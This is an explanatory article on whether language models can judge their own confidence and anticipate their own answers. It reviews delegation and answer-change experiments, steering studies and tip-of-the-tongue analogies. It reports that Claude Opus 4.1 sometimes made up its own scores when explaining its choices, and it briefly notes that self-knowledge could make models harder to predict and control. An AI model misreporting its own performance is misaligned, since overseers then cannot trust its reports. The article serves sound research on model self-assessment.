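# Knowing what one will say and knowing how sure one is: output anticipation and confidence in language models

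## What is the difference between knowing how sure you are and knowing what you will say?

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own internal states and use that information to control one's behavior. A student uses it when she notices that she has not yet learned a chapter and goes back to it. Psychologists have long studied metacognition in people and, for about two decades, in other primates. Since around 2023, computer scientists have been asking whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything like it. They disagree about what the word should cover. According to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), many authors use it whenever a model reflects on its output and revises it, which is much looser than the psychologists' definition.

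Estimating how good one's coming answer is likely to be is different from predicting what that answer will be, and a system could in principle do either without the other. A model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can ask for help or decline to answer, while a model that can predict its own output can adjust it in advance. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, warns that a system with inside information about itself may also be harder for people to predict and control.

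### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model computes, from the text so far, the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When a multiple-choice question calls for a single letter, the answer takes only one such step, and researchers can treat the token probabilities of A, B, C and D as the model's distribution over answers. Some companies do not release these probabilities, so researchers can only estimate the distribution by asking the same question many times and counting the replies.

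The temperature setting controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws one at random in proportion to the unadjusted probabilities.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, so high entropy means uncertainty. It is the sum of −p ln p over all the options, where p is each option's probability, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. With four options, entropy ranges from zero, when one option has all the probability, to about 1.39 nats, when all four are equally likely.

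Many recent models also have a thinking mode, in which they write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such systems as generating and comparing several answers along the way. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches the final letter, and Ackerman found very little entropy remaining across the options.

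Post-training follows a model's initial training on text prediction. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to give the kinds of responses people prefer. This affects how the model expresses itself as well as what it can do. People tend to prefer answers that don't express doubt, and Steyvers and Peters (2025) suggest in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that this may be one reason models so seldom express it.

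### The same confidence, a different answer

Suppose a model assigns the options A to D the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. Its most probable answer is A, and the entropy is 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.186 + 0.105, or about 0.96 nats.

If A and B swap values, the sum has the same four terms in a different order, so the entropy is still 0.96 nats and the highest probability is still 0.60, but the answer is now B. The four values can be assigned to the four letters in 24 ways, all with the same entropy, and each letter has the highest probability in six of them. Someone who learns only that the entropy is 0.96 nats, or that the model is 60 percent sure, therefore learns nothing about which letter the model will answer.

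Conversely, knowing that the model will answer A does not show whether it is nearly certain or close to guessing. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the most probable answer is A, as in the original case, but the entropy is only about 0.17 nats.

The full list of four probabilities determines both the model's answer and how sure it is, so a model that could consult the whole list would know both. A model could know how sure it is without knowing its answer only if the rest of the computation received a summary, such as "this one is hard", that left out the letter. Whether language models use such a summary is an empirical question that this arithmetic cannot settle.

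Three terms keep the abilities distinct:

- Confidence assessment is judging how likely one's answer is to be correct, whatever that answer is.
- Output anticipation is having usable information about which answer one would give, before giving it.
- Output modulation is changing what one says, as the task requires, on the basis of output anticipation.

Ackerman summarizes the contrast by saying that models may "know that they know" or "know what they know". In the example, a model that can assess its confidence could pass the question to somebody more reliable without having any information that it would answer A. A model told to give any answer except its usual one needs that information, because it has to rule out A and choose something else. A changed answer is weak evidence that it did so, since a model that picked letters at random would avoid A three times in four.

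A model doesn't always have a single answer it would give. At temperature 1, the model in the example answers A only six times in ten, so it can only anticipate a tendency. Ackerman deals with this by recording a baseline answer to every question before any test begins. Depending on the model, the baseline is its answer at temperature 0, the option it assigns the highest probability, or its most common answer over repeated runs.

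### Information, access and use

"Knowing", applied to a language model, conflates three things that can fail separately. The information must exist somewhere in the model. The model must have access to it, meaning that the information can influence something besides the process it ordinarily feeds. And the model must use it for whatever goal the task sets, such as skipping a question or avoiding a letter.

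A model can contain information that it cannot access. Ackerman points out that token probabilities are unavailable to a model while it is choosing its tokens, because they come out of the final layer. At best, the model can access an earlier internal signal that correlates with them. A researcher who reads the probabilities from outside has found information in the system but has not yet shown that the model can use it.

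In the studies Steyvers and Peters review, confidence measured from token probabilities separates correct from incorrect answers better than the confidence models state in words. The stated confidence therefore leaves out some of what the models represent, though this comparison doesn't show whether they can't access that information or don't use it. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude from the literature on self-prediction that models often have information that predicts their success, but that it often doesn't change what they do.

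With output anticipation, the model almost certainly has the information when it answers, since a model about to output A must contain something that makes it output A. It is less clear whether the model can use that information for anything else. Ackerman reports a suggestive case in which xAI's Grok 3 could pass questions to a teammate, and when free to comment it sometimes added what it would have answered itself. On one set of factual questions, these remarks often matched its baseline answers. Yet on the same questions, Grok 3 showed no ability to steer away from its baseline answers when a different game called for it. Ackerman takes this as a possible sign that attending to an internal state differs from using it strategically. However, the evidence that Grok 3 was attending to an internal state is thin. It wrote the remarks after it had made its decision, and writing "If I were to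 answer, I would say" followed by an answer may be no more than answering the question.

### The word on the tip of the tongue

People are sometimes confident that they know an answer they can't recall. The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* defines this tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling of imminent retrieval despite a failure to recall. Its example is someone who can't name the highest mountain in South America, Aconcagua, but feels that the name will come at any moment. Ackerman compares this state to a model that can judge whether it will get a question right without being aware of which answer it will give.

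In one account of how the feeling can arise without the word, set out in *The Tip-of-the-Tongue Phenomenon*, the person gauges the strength of a memory signal, and the feeling appears once partial cues such as familiarity pass a threshold. *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* attributes the feeling to mental shortcuts, in which people use whatever information they can reach to estimate what else is probably in memory, through processes that differ from those that direct retrieval. Either account allows a judgment of confidence that does not depend on retrieving the answer. Language models would need to make such judgments too if knowing how sure they are is separate from knowing what they will say.

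The feeling is also informative. In *Tip-of-the-Tongue and Feeling-of-Knowing Experiences Enhance Metacognitive Sensitivity of Confidence Evaluation*, Pournaghdali, Schwartz and Soto (2025) asked people for the names of celebrities and the answers to general-knowledge questions. When participants couldn't recall an answer, they rated their sense of knowing it, took a recognition test and rated their confidence in their response. Their confidence ratings better separated right responses from wrong ones when they had a tip-of-the-tongue experience.

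The analogy has limits. People in this state can often supply the first letter of the missing word or a word that sounds like it, so they have partial access to the content. They also fail to produce the word, whereas a language model that has to answer with a letter will give one.

### Two kinds of animal test

Ackerman took the designs of his two tests from research on animals, which cannot describe their states of mind. The most common design in that research is the opt-out test, in which an animal may decline a trial. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed six monkeys a series of five images, then two images from the series, and the monkeys had to pick the one that had come earlier. On two thirds of the trials, the monkey could first accept or decline the test. A correct choice earned two food pellets, an error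 earned nothing and brought a time-out, and declining always earned one pellet. Guessing would also earn one pellet on average but would risk a time-out, so a monkey does best to decline when it does not remember.

As expected, the monkeys declined the test more often when the two images had appeared close together in the series, which made it harder. They were also more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take.

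Such results have other possible explanations. An animal may have learned that certain visible features of a problem are associated with failure, or it may notice its own hesitation, which an onlooker could notice too. Templer and colleagues ruled out response time as the cue because it did not vary with the distance between the images. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, credit the psychologist Josef Perner with a deeper objection, that it is hard to tell from behavior alone whether an animal is only uncertain or also knows that it is uncertain. Ackerman's Delegate Game, in which a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, is an opt-out test and has the same problems.

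The other kind of test looks at preparation for a future need. In an experiment described in the review *Time in mind*, western scrub-jays learned that one room provided breakfast and another did not. When they unexpectedly got food they could store, they put away an average of about 16.3 items in the room without breakfast and about 5.4 in the other. In a common variant, an animal must choose a tool for a later task. The standing objection to this variant is that the animal may just prefer whichever object has brought it food in the past.

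In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tried to rule out associative learning as an explanation for apparent planning. A crow saw one of two baited devices, chose among five objects five minutes later with the device out of sight, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. One device needed a stone and the other a hook, so the right object for one was a distractor for the other. A stick, the object most strongly linked to past rewards, was always wrong. Three of the four crows chose correctly nine, seven and seven times out of ten, and the fourth did so three times, where chance would give two. The experimenters could not completely exclude associative learning, and four birds is a small sample.

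These experiments carry over to language models less directly than the opt-out experiments do. A crow has to anticipate a situation and what it will need there, which is not quite the same as anticipating its own response to a question. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model has to avoid repeating an earlier answer that it cannot see. The game shares with the crow experiments the general idea of acting now on a prediction about oneself, but its procedure is mostly different.

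### Why not ask the model?

Researchers usually study people's self-knowledge by asking them questions. Language models can answer such questions too, but they would answer fluently whether or not they had anything to report. Their training text includes a vast amount of human writing about doubt, certainty and self-examination, and Ackerman argues that a model can produce a convincing introspective report by matching patterns in that text to the conversation.

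Ackerman has some evidence for this. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 explained its decisions in the Delegate Game, it tracked its teammate's score fairly well but sometimes made up its own, giving it as 22 percent correct in one explanation and 64 percent in another. Ackerman also asked a range of models directly how confident they were of getting each question right, and compared these ratings with their choices in the game. The ratings were generally more closely tied than the choices to surface features of the questions, such as topic and length, and in most cases less closely tied to the entropy of the models' baseline answers.

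A game makes imitation harder because it ties an internal state to an arbitrary action. Human writing has no examples of when this particular system should pass a given question to a teammate with a given record. Imitation is still possible, since a model can pass whatever questions look difficult for people in general, and Ackerman found that models often do something like this.

Self-reports may still be useful. Liu and colleagues cite work in which recent models such as GPT-5 were about as good as people at describing how they had weighed the factors in a decision. But researchers still have to compare such descriptions with the models' decisions to tell whether they are accurate.

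Ackerman gave both games to the same models and found that the pattern of successes differed between the two games. Ackerman suggested that anticipating one's output and adjusting it to fit the task is "a separate and rarer skill than assessing confidence", but this claim is still open to question.

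## Can models tell whether they will be right, and act on it?

Language models can usually tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance, and many use this to some extent when deciding whether to answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models built at the AI company Anthropic. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 70 percent were right about 70 percent of the time. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback also looked badly calibrated, although raising the temperature to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities, largely fixed this.

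Kadavath and colleagues then trained a model to estimate, from a question alone, how likely it was to answer correctly. They had it answer each training question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the target. Given two new trivia questions, one it usually got right and one it usually got wrong, the model gave the first a higher estimate about 86 percent of the time. After training on trivia alone, the figure was 93 percent for arithmetic but only 69 percent for Python programming and 61 percent for completing a passage of a story. They noted that such a model could be learning how hard a question is in general instead of whether it knows the answer. Later tests of confidence have faced the same problem.

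### How well confidence predicts correctness

The percentages in the last paragraph are values of the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. A model that is 95 percent confident in every right answer and 90 percent confident in every wrong one has an AUC of 1, but it is far too confident in its wrong answers. In a less extreme case from Steyvers and Peters, the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but was consistently higher than its accuracy.

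When Liu and colleagues surveyed the field in July 2026, researchers had generally found that models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones weakly to moderately well. Overconfidence is common in smaller models on most tasks and in larger models on hard tasks. In one study they review, leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but their predictions didn't improve as they gained experience with a task, and reasoning models predicted no better than others. In another, long chains of reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at assessing them. In a few experiments, commercial models have outperformed people, for example at judging their own predictions of American football games, but these experiments tend to use fewer than 50 examples.

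Part of the problem may be that researchers ask about the wrong thing. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 38 tasks to 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities such as the effort the task took and its own ability. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, using each model's best rating instead of its confidence raised the AUC by an average of 10.1 percentage points for proprietary models and 8.4 points for open ones. On harder tasks, the gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points. These averages somewhat overstate the advantage, because picking the best of seven ratings after the fact would produce some gain by luck. Still, effort was also better calibrated than confidence, and it added information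 when combined with confidence.

Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which is hard to explain if the ratings reflect only how difficult a task looks. However, the models gave all of these ratings after answering, when they could inspect what they had written. The ratings show that models can assess a finished answer, which is easier than deciding in advance whether to attempt one.

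### How the Delegate Game works

Ackerman's Delegate Game tests that decision. Ackerman first marks the model's baseline answers as right or wrong.

In the game itself, the prompt begins with a record of 50 questions from the same question set. For each question, the model sees its own earlier answer but isn't told whether it was right. It also sees whether its teammate was right, though not the teammate's answer, so it can estimate the teammate's accuracy. The teammate is fictional, which lets Ackerman set that accuracy to whatever the experiment requires.

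The model then gets new questions, and it can answer each one or pass it to the teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many right as possible, so the model should answer whenever it is more likely than the teammate to be right. Suppose each would get half the questions right, and the teammate does equally well on all kinds of question. If the model delegates at random, the team scores 50 percent. If it can predict exactly which questions it would get wrong and delegates only those, the teammate answers half of them correctly and the team scores 75 percent.

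Ackerman used 447 difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA. Since these sets differ in subject and format, Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote the wrong options for the latter. A panel of other companies' models judged any short answer that did not match the reference answer exactly. The 17 models averaged between 30 and 75 percent on the multiple-choice sets and between 9 and 42 percent on the short-answer sets, so all of them had some questions to keep and some to give away.

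The converted sets helped explain why models had seemed to be poor judges of their factual knowledge in early results. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, eight of 11 models were more accurate on the GPQA questions they kept than their baseline scores would predict, but only two were on SimpleQA. Several of the models that showed no such gain on the factual questions did show one when the questions were multiple choice. Much of the remaining gap came from models that delegated too much or too little, or that changed their answers. In the full study, Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions or between the two formats.

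### Separating confidence from apparent difficulty

As in the opt-out tests with animals, a model could decide which questions to delegate by using their visible features instead of its own confidence. If long questions tend to be hard, a model that delegated every long question would delegate many that it would get wrong. An outsider could pick out the same questions by following the same rule, without knowing how confident the model was.

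Ackerman therefore measured the partial correlation between the model's decisions and its baseline results. An ordinary correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A partial correlation does the same after removing the influence of other quantities. To compute it, one predicts the decisions from features such as question length, predicts the baseline results from the same features, and then correlates the errors of the two predictions. If a model delegates only because questions are long, the partial correlation is zero. If it delegates the long questions it would get wrong and answers the ones it would get right, the partial correlation is positive.

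Ackerman's controls included each question's length and its share of non-letter characters. For GPQA they also included the scientific field and a human rating of difficulty, and for SimpleQA the topic and the type of answer. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman added the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. This last control is useful because it can capture cues that the researcher never thought of, as long as they affect the model's estimate.

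### How the models did

Even with these controls, many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong at baseline, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was 0.3, and few models had a significant result on all four sets. As a rough guide, if a model would get half the questions wrong and delegated half of all questions, an ordinary correlation of 0.3 would mean that it delegated 65 percent of the questions it would get wrong and 35 percent of those it would get right.

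Newer models generally did better. The trend was significant on three of the question sets and just missed significance on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. One exception in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* was GPT-4.1, which did noticeably worse than the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 tended to be confident when it was wrong and unsure when it was right, which would make even an accurate reading of its own confidence less useful.

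Correctness is a harsh standard because a model may be certain of a wrong answer. If it then keeps the question, it has used its confidence properly but is still penalized. Ackerman found that the models' baseline token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.5 to 0.75, or from chance to moderately good. It is fairer to test whether a model delegates the questions on which it was uncertain, since this shows whether it can access and use its confidence. Ackerman measured this with the partial correlation between the models' decisions and the entropy of their baseline answers. The correlation was significant for most of the models that release token probabilities and reached nearly 0.5 for the best of them.

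This second measure covers only the multiple-choice sets, because entropy is hard to define over short answers that can take endless forms. Models in thinking mode also did worse on it, but their final answers have so little entropy that there is not much for their decisions to follow.

The practical benefit was small. Only Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Most teams scored well below that level. A weak signal alone does not explain this. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, an equally good teammate would raise the team's score from 50 to 57.5 percent, provided the model gave the same answers in the game as at baseline. Real models lost that advantage in other ways, some of which also affect how the correlations should be interpreted.

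### Objections to the game

The controls may have missed something. Models did rely on surface cues, often as much as on anything related to their own confidence, and they often misread them. Nearly 30 percent of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were associated with questions on which the models did better than average. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions that asked for a number, although these were among their stronger questions. Partial correlation removes the influence of measured cues only, and Ackerman acknowledges that others could remain. Companies might also have trained their models to know what kinds of question they are bad at. Ackerman replies that models from many companies succeeded, including on obscure facts for which nobody is likely to have prepared them. This makes special training unlikely to explain the whole pattern,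 but it is weaker evidence against an unmeasured cue that all the models share.

Some models also rarely delegate, whatever their confidence. To measure this bias, Ackerman took the share of questions the model answered despite having got them wrong at baseline and multiplied it by the teammate's accuracy. He then subtracted the share it delegated despite having got them right, multiplied by the teammate's error rate. A positive score means the model is too reluctant to delegate. With a teammate who is right 80 percent of the time, unwise answers count four times as much as needless delegations. OpenAI's models had a significant bias toward answering in all but one of 16 combinations of model and question set. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, while others, such as Grok 3, delegated too much.

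This bias makes the game a poor measure of how much information a model has. Of two models with equally good access to their confidence, one could score far worse because it requires much less confidence before it answers. Ackerman suspects this explains GPT-5's weak results, and attributes such biases to a "personality" that post-training instills. Bias lowers a model's score, so it can't account for the positive results.

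The models' answers were also unstable. When models chose to answer, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30 percent of the time, and weaker models were the least consistent. The game gave them no reason to change their answers, so the wording of the prompt must have influenced them, and their confidence may have shifted too. If so, baseline entropy is an imperfect measure of how sure a model was when it made its decision, which, like the bias, would tend to weaken the correlation. Excluding the questions with changed answers reduced the advantage of newer models but didn't eliminate it. The pattern was much the same when Ackerman reran the game for some models with a different random selection of questions.

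A more serious objection is that a model could delegate when it is unsure without any part of it assessing its confidence. In the multiple-choice game, the option to delegate is one more letter alongside A, B, C and D, and the model scores all five in a single step. Suppose that the letter for delegating always scores 2. On an easy question, the right answer scores 5, so the model chooses it. On a hard question, none of the answers scores above 1, so the model delegates. Its decisions would correlate with its entropy only because the answers score below a fixed alternative when the model is unsure.

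Ackerman tested this with a version of the game in which the model first outputs only its decision to answer or delegate. If it decides to answer, it sees the question again and gives its answer, so the possible answers no longer compete with the option to delegate. Ackerman selected models that had done well in the original game. They still mostly showed the correlation with entropy, but it was weaker. Competition between the options may therefore have produced part of the original effect. However, Ackerman concedes that the two-step format is awkward and may have confused the models, which could also explain the drop.

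### Does confidence cause the decision?

Correlations cannot show that a model delegates because it is unsure. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to change a model's confidence directly and see whether its decisions changed too. Models answered SimpleQA questions first with four options and then with a fifth option to abstain.

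GPT-4o's accuracy was 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question. When it was allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6 percent of the questions and answered 69.1 percent of the rest correctly. Its confidence in its original answers predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's general difficulty, the availability of relevant knowledge or any measured feature of the question's wording. These controls include a numerical summary of the whole question's meaning, which goes further than Ackerman's use of labels such as topic and type of answer. The other models that Kumaran and colleagues analyzed behaved similarly.

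GPT-4o nonetheless acted only loosely on its confidence. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.90, so if it had answered only the 43 percent of questions on which it was most confident, it should have made far fewer errors. This AUC is well above the range Ackerman found, perhaps partly because the wrong options differed. Kumaran and colleagues included one unrelated option in each question, such as "Golden Gate" as the possible recipient of an engineering award, whereas Ackerman asked for plausible alternatives.

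For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could alter. They averaged the activations from 25 questions on which the model was confident, subtracted the average from 25 on which it was not, and added the difference to the model's activations as it processed new questions. Pushing toward low confidence made the model abstain 66.5 percent of the time, and pushing toward high confidence cut this to 7.0 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent, as one would expect if it was guessing more often.

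It is less certain that they changed only confidence. They defined a confident question as one where the model's best answer had a much higher probability than the option to abstain. The difference they extracted could therefore include a tendency to abstain as well as confidence, even though they used only questions that the model had answered correctly. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence accounts for 67.1 percent of the effect, and a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounts for 26.2 percent. But their measure of the shift includes the probability of abstaining, which is very close to the outcome that the shift is meant to explain.

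The competition between options is also a problem here, because abstaining was a fifth numbered option beside the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues partly address this with a separate step, in which they showed each model its original answer and asked how sure it was. This stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models, even after controlling for the token probabilities, although it was worse than the token probabilities at predicting which answers were right. The decision to abstain thus seems to depend on more than how strongly the model favors one answer over the others.

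### Would a confidence rating do as well?

The simplest alternative to the Delegate Game is to ask a model how confident it is. Ackerman did this by having models choose among eight ranges, from below 5 percent to above 90 percent. Their ratings generally followed surface cues more closely, and entropy less closely, than their choices in the game did. The game therefore seems to reveal more of whatever access a model has to its own confidence when it is about to answer.

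Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, in which the model could pass on a question or answer it, gaining a point for a right answer and losing one for a wrong answer. The results were broadly similar, but the models' decisions were more closely related to how hard they thought the question would be for people, with a difference in AUC of 0.07. Their relation to entropy was weaker by 0.036, a difference just short of significance. On these figures, adding the teammate brings a modest improvement. This may be because the teammate's record gives the model a new standard to compare itself with, which makes a general idea of what counts as a hard question less useful.

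Ratings can still help a user decide which answers to check. In a smaller comparison by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, models rated their ability after answering, and the AUC reached 0.89 for both GPT 5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This result does not show whether the models would have acted on the same information themselves.

### Models released since August 2025

The models in Ackerman's study came out between early 2024 and August 2025. No Delegate Game results appear to have been published for later models, and Ackerman listed tracking new models as future work in a presentation at the ICLR 2026 conference. Newer models have tended to do better, so the 2025 scores may understate what current models can do.

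The nearest substitute is an experiment in which Bhattacharyya and colleagues let later models abstain on hard tasks. In some conditions, they first told the model to reflect on its confidence, the effort required, its ability or all three. The table gives the percentage of attempted questions that each model got right.

| Model | Had to answer | Could abstain | Reflected on confidence first | Reflected on all three first |
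|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 29.3 |

Every model was more accurate when it could abstain, but the gains ranged from 0.1 points for Gemini to 6.3 for GPT. Reflection helped Claude and DeepSeek considerably and the others little. Reflecting on effort and ability made Gemini's advance ratings more informative about which questions it would get right, but it hardly used those ratings to decide when to abstain. The same was true of the open models. A model's failure to abstain is therefore poor evidence that it lacks information about whether it will be right.

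Models can also act on signs of confidence that are unrelated to their chances of being right. *Nudgeability* (2026) interrupted models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families while they were reasoning about whether to answer a question or delegate it to a tool, inserted a first-person sentence expressing confidence, doubt or neither, and let them continue. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, Qwen3-32B delegated 10.1 percent of the questions without an inserted sentence, 8.2 percent after a neutral sentence and 45.2 percent after a sentence of doubt. A sentence of confidence had little effect, lowering the rate to 6.9 percent, perhaps because the model was already delegating few questions. Smaller models in both families also delegated more after a sentence of doubt, even though the questions were no harder.

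## Can models avoid repeating an answer they cannot see?

Many recent models can sometimes avoid repeating an answer they cannot see. When Ackerman told models that an earlier answer they could not see was wrong, most changed it more often than they otherwise would have. It is much less certain that they did so by anticipating the answer, because a model can also change its answer by guessing or by avoiding the choice that looks obvious.

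### How the Second Chance Game works

Ackerman compares the Second Chance Game to retaking an old test with a marking sheet. The sheet shows which questions you got wrong but not your answers, which you no longer remember. A good strategy is to read each question, notice which answer comes to mind and, if you got that question wrong before, give a different answer.

The model's baseline answer corresponds to the old test. In a new conversation, Ackerman gives the model the question again and a history with its answer removed. He then tells it, "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer," even if the baseline answer was right. The model succeeds if its new answer differs from the baseline answer, whether or not the new one is correct.

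The model has no memory of the earlier conversation, and nothing in the new one reveals what it said. It therefore needs both output anticipation and output modulation to avoid the baseline answer reliably, and a model that fails may lack either one.

Some answers would change anyway, as they did in the Delegate Game. To measure this instability, Ackerman runs a neutral version of the game with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." He also removes from the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, a line about the previous and new answers. Everything else stays the same, and the model still cannot see its earlier answer.

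The score is the rise in changed answers over the neutral version, divided by the largest rise possible:

normalized change rate = (game change rate − neutral change rate) / (100% − neutral change rate)

Suppose a model changes 20 percent of its answers after the neutral message and 50 percent in the game. The rise is 30 points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.375. The score is 0 if being told the answer was wrong made no difference, and 1 if the model changed every answer.

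A high score does not by itself show that a model has information about its earlier answers. If the same model picked one of the four letters at random in the game, it would change 75 percent of its answers and score 55/80, or about 0.69. The formula also gives higher scores to unstable models for the same increase. A 30-point rise from 50 to 80 percent scores 0.6, while one from 20 to 50 percent scores 0.375.

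### How the models did

Larger and more recent models were more likely to succeed, though some capable models lagged behind. Ackerman takes this as a sign that post-training may matter as well as size. Success did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions, or between multiple-choice and short-answer formats.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, and all of them fell well short of the 75 percent that random choice would produce. The interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gave a quarter instead of a half. The paper's figure is more reliable because its analysis is later and covers more models.

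Ackerman also tested a milder version, which removed the first line of the system prompt and asked the model to "choose again" instead of to choose a different answer. According to the interim report, the stronger wording raised the rate of changed answers by 3.0 percentage points on GPQA and 4.4 points on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* treats this as further evidence that the models were acting strategically. The increase shows that they responded to the request, but so would a model that guessed whenever someone asked it for a different answer.

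### Three other ways to change an answer

Ackerman considers three ways a model could raise its change rate without anticipating its output. It could choose at random, pick an option it considers implausible, or make its choices noisier. Testing for these strategies requires the probabilities of the four options, so he analyzed only the multiple-choice questions and the 12 models for which he had those probabilities, counting a model's thinking and non-thinking modes separately.

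To test whether the models were choosing at random, Ackerman looked at the questions each model had got wrong at baseline. Random picks would be right about a quarter of the time. Every model with a significantly raised change rate did better than chance, so none was simply guessing.

A model could also choose a clearly wrong option because that option is unlikely to have been its earlier answer. It would then seldom choose the runner-up, the option it had ranked second at baseline. If it ruled out its baseline answer and chose randomly among the other three, it would pick the runner-up a third of the time. The interim report gives figures for four models, which picked the runner-up in 43.5 to 73.1 percent of the cases where they changed their answer. GPT-4.1 did so 56.7 percent of the time on GPQA and 70.8 percent on the SimpleQA questions. In the paper, most models chose the runner-up more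 often than chance, but Ackerman could not rule out that several others used the strategy of choosing clearly wrong options.

Those others include both Gemini models in thinking mode. The test may be a poor one for them because so little entropy is left in their final answers that the second-ranked option may mean very little.

The last strategy is to add noise. If a model makes its choices more erratic, its probabilities should spread out, so Ackerman checked whether entropy was higher in the game than at baseline, and for several models it was. Most of these models did not have higher entropy after the neutral message, which has the same odd format with a missing answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the format simply confused them. Ackerman suggests that they may be adding variability to make up for being unable to anticipate their answers.

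Other models became more decisive. In the interim report, GPT-4.1's entropy fell by 0.39 nats on GPQA and 0.20 on the SimpleQA questions, while Grok 3's rose by 0.10 and 0.18. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* described GPT-4.1 as the strongest case for output anticipation, because the model changed many answers, tended to switch to its second choice and lowered the probability of the other options.

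Ackerman reports the tests in order, up to the first one a model fails. The table gives the outcome for each model. All the models were released between March 2024 and July 2025.

| Model | GPQA | SimpleQA (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Passed all | Passed all |
| GPT-4o | Passed all | Passed all |
| GPT-4o Mini | Passed all | Passed all |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (no thinking) | Passed all | No significant rise in changes |
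| Grok 3 | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Qwen 3 | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (no thinking) | Entropy rose | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No significant rise in changes | Entropy rose |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Did not favor second choice | Did not favor second choice |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (thinking) | Did not favor second choice | Did not favor second choice |
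| DeepSeek Chat | No significant rise in changes | Did not favor second choice |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant rise in changes | No significant rise in changes |

Eleven of the 12 models changed significantly more answers on at least one of the two sets of questions, but only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every test on both. All three come from OpenAI and probably share much of their training, so their results are not independent. GPT-4o Mini is a small model, which suggests that size does not explain why these three passed. Ackerman again points to post-training as a possible reason.

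### What a change in entropy can show

The entropy test decides more of these outcomes than any other test. It accounts for seven of the failures and is the only test that separates Grok 3 and Qwen 3 from the OpenAI models. But a model that anticipates its answer perfectly can have higher entropy in the game than at baseline.

Some made-up numbers illustrate this. The model in the earlier example gives options A to D probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03. In the game, it identifies A as the answer it would have given and rules it out. The other three probabilities scale up to 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075, and the entropy falls from 0.96 to 0.72 nats. If the model is instead nearly certain at baseline, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, ruling out A leaves it little reason to prefer any of the others. Their probabilities become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and the entropy rises from 0.25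 to 0.95 nats.

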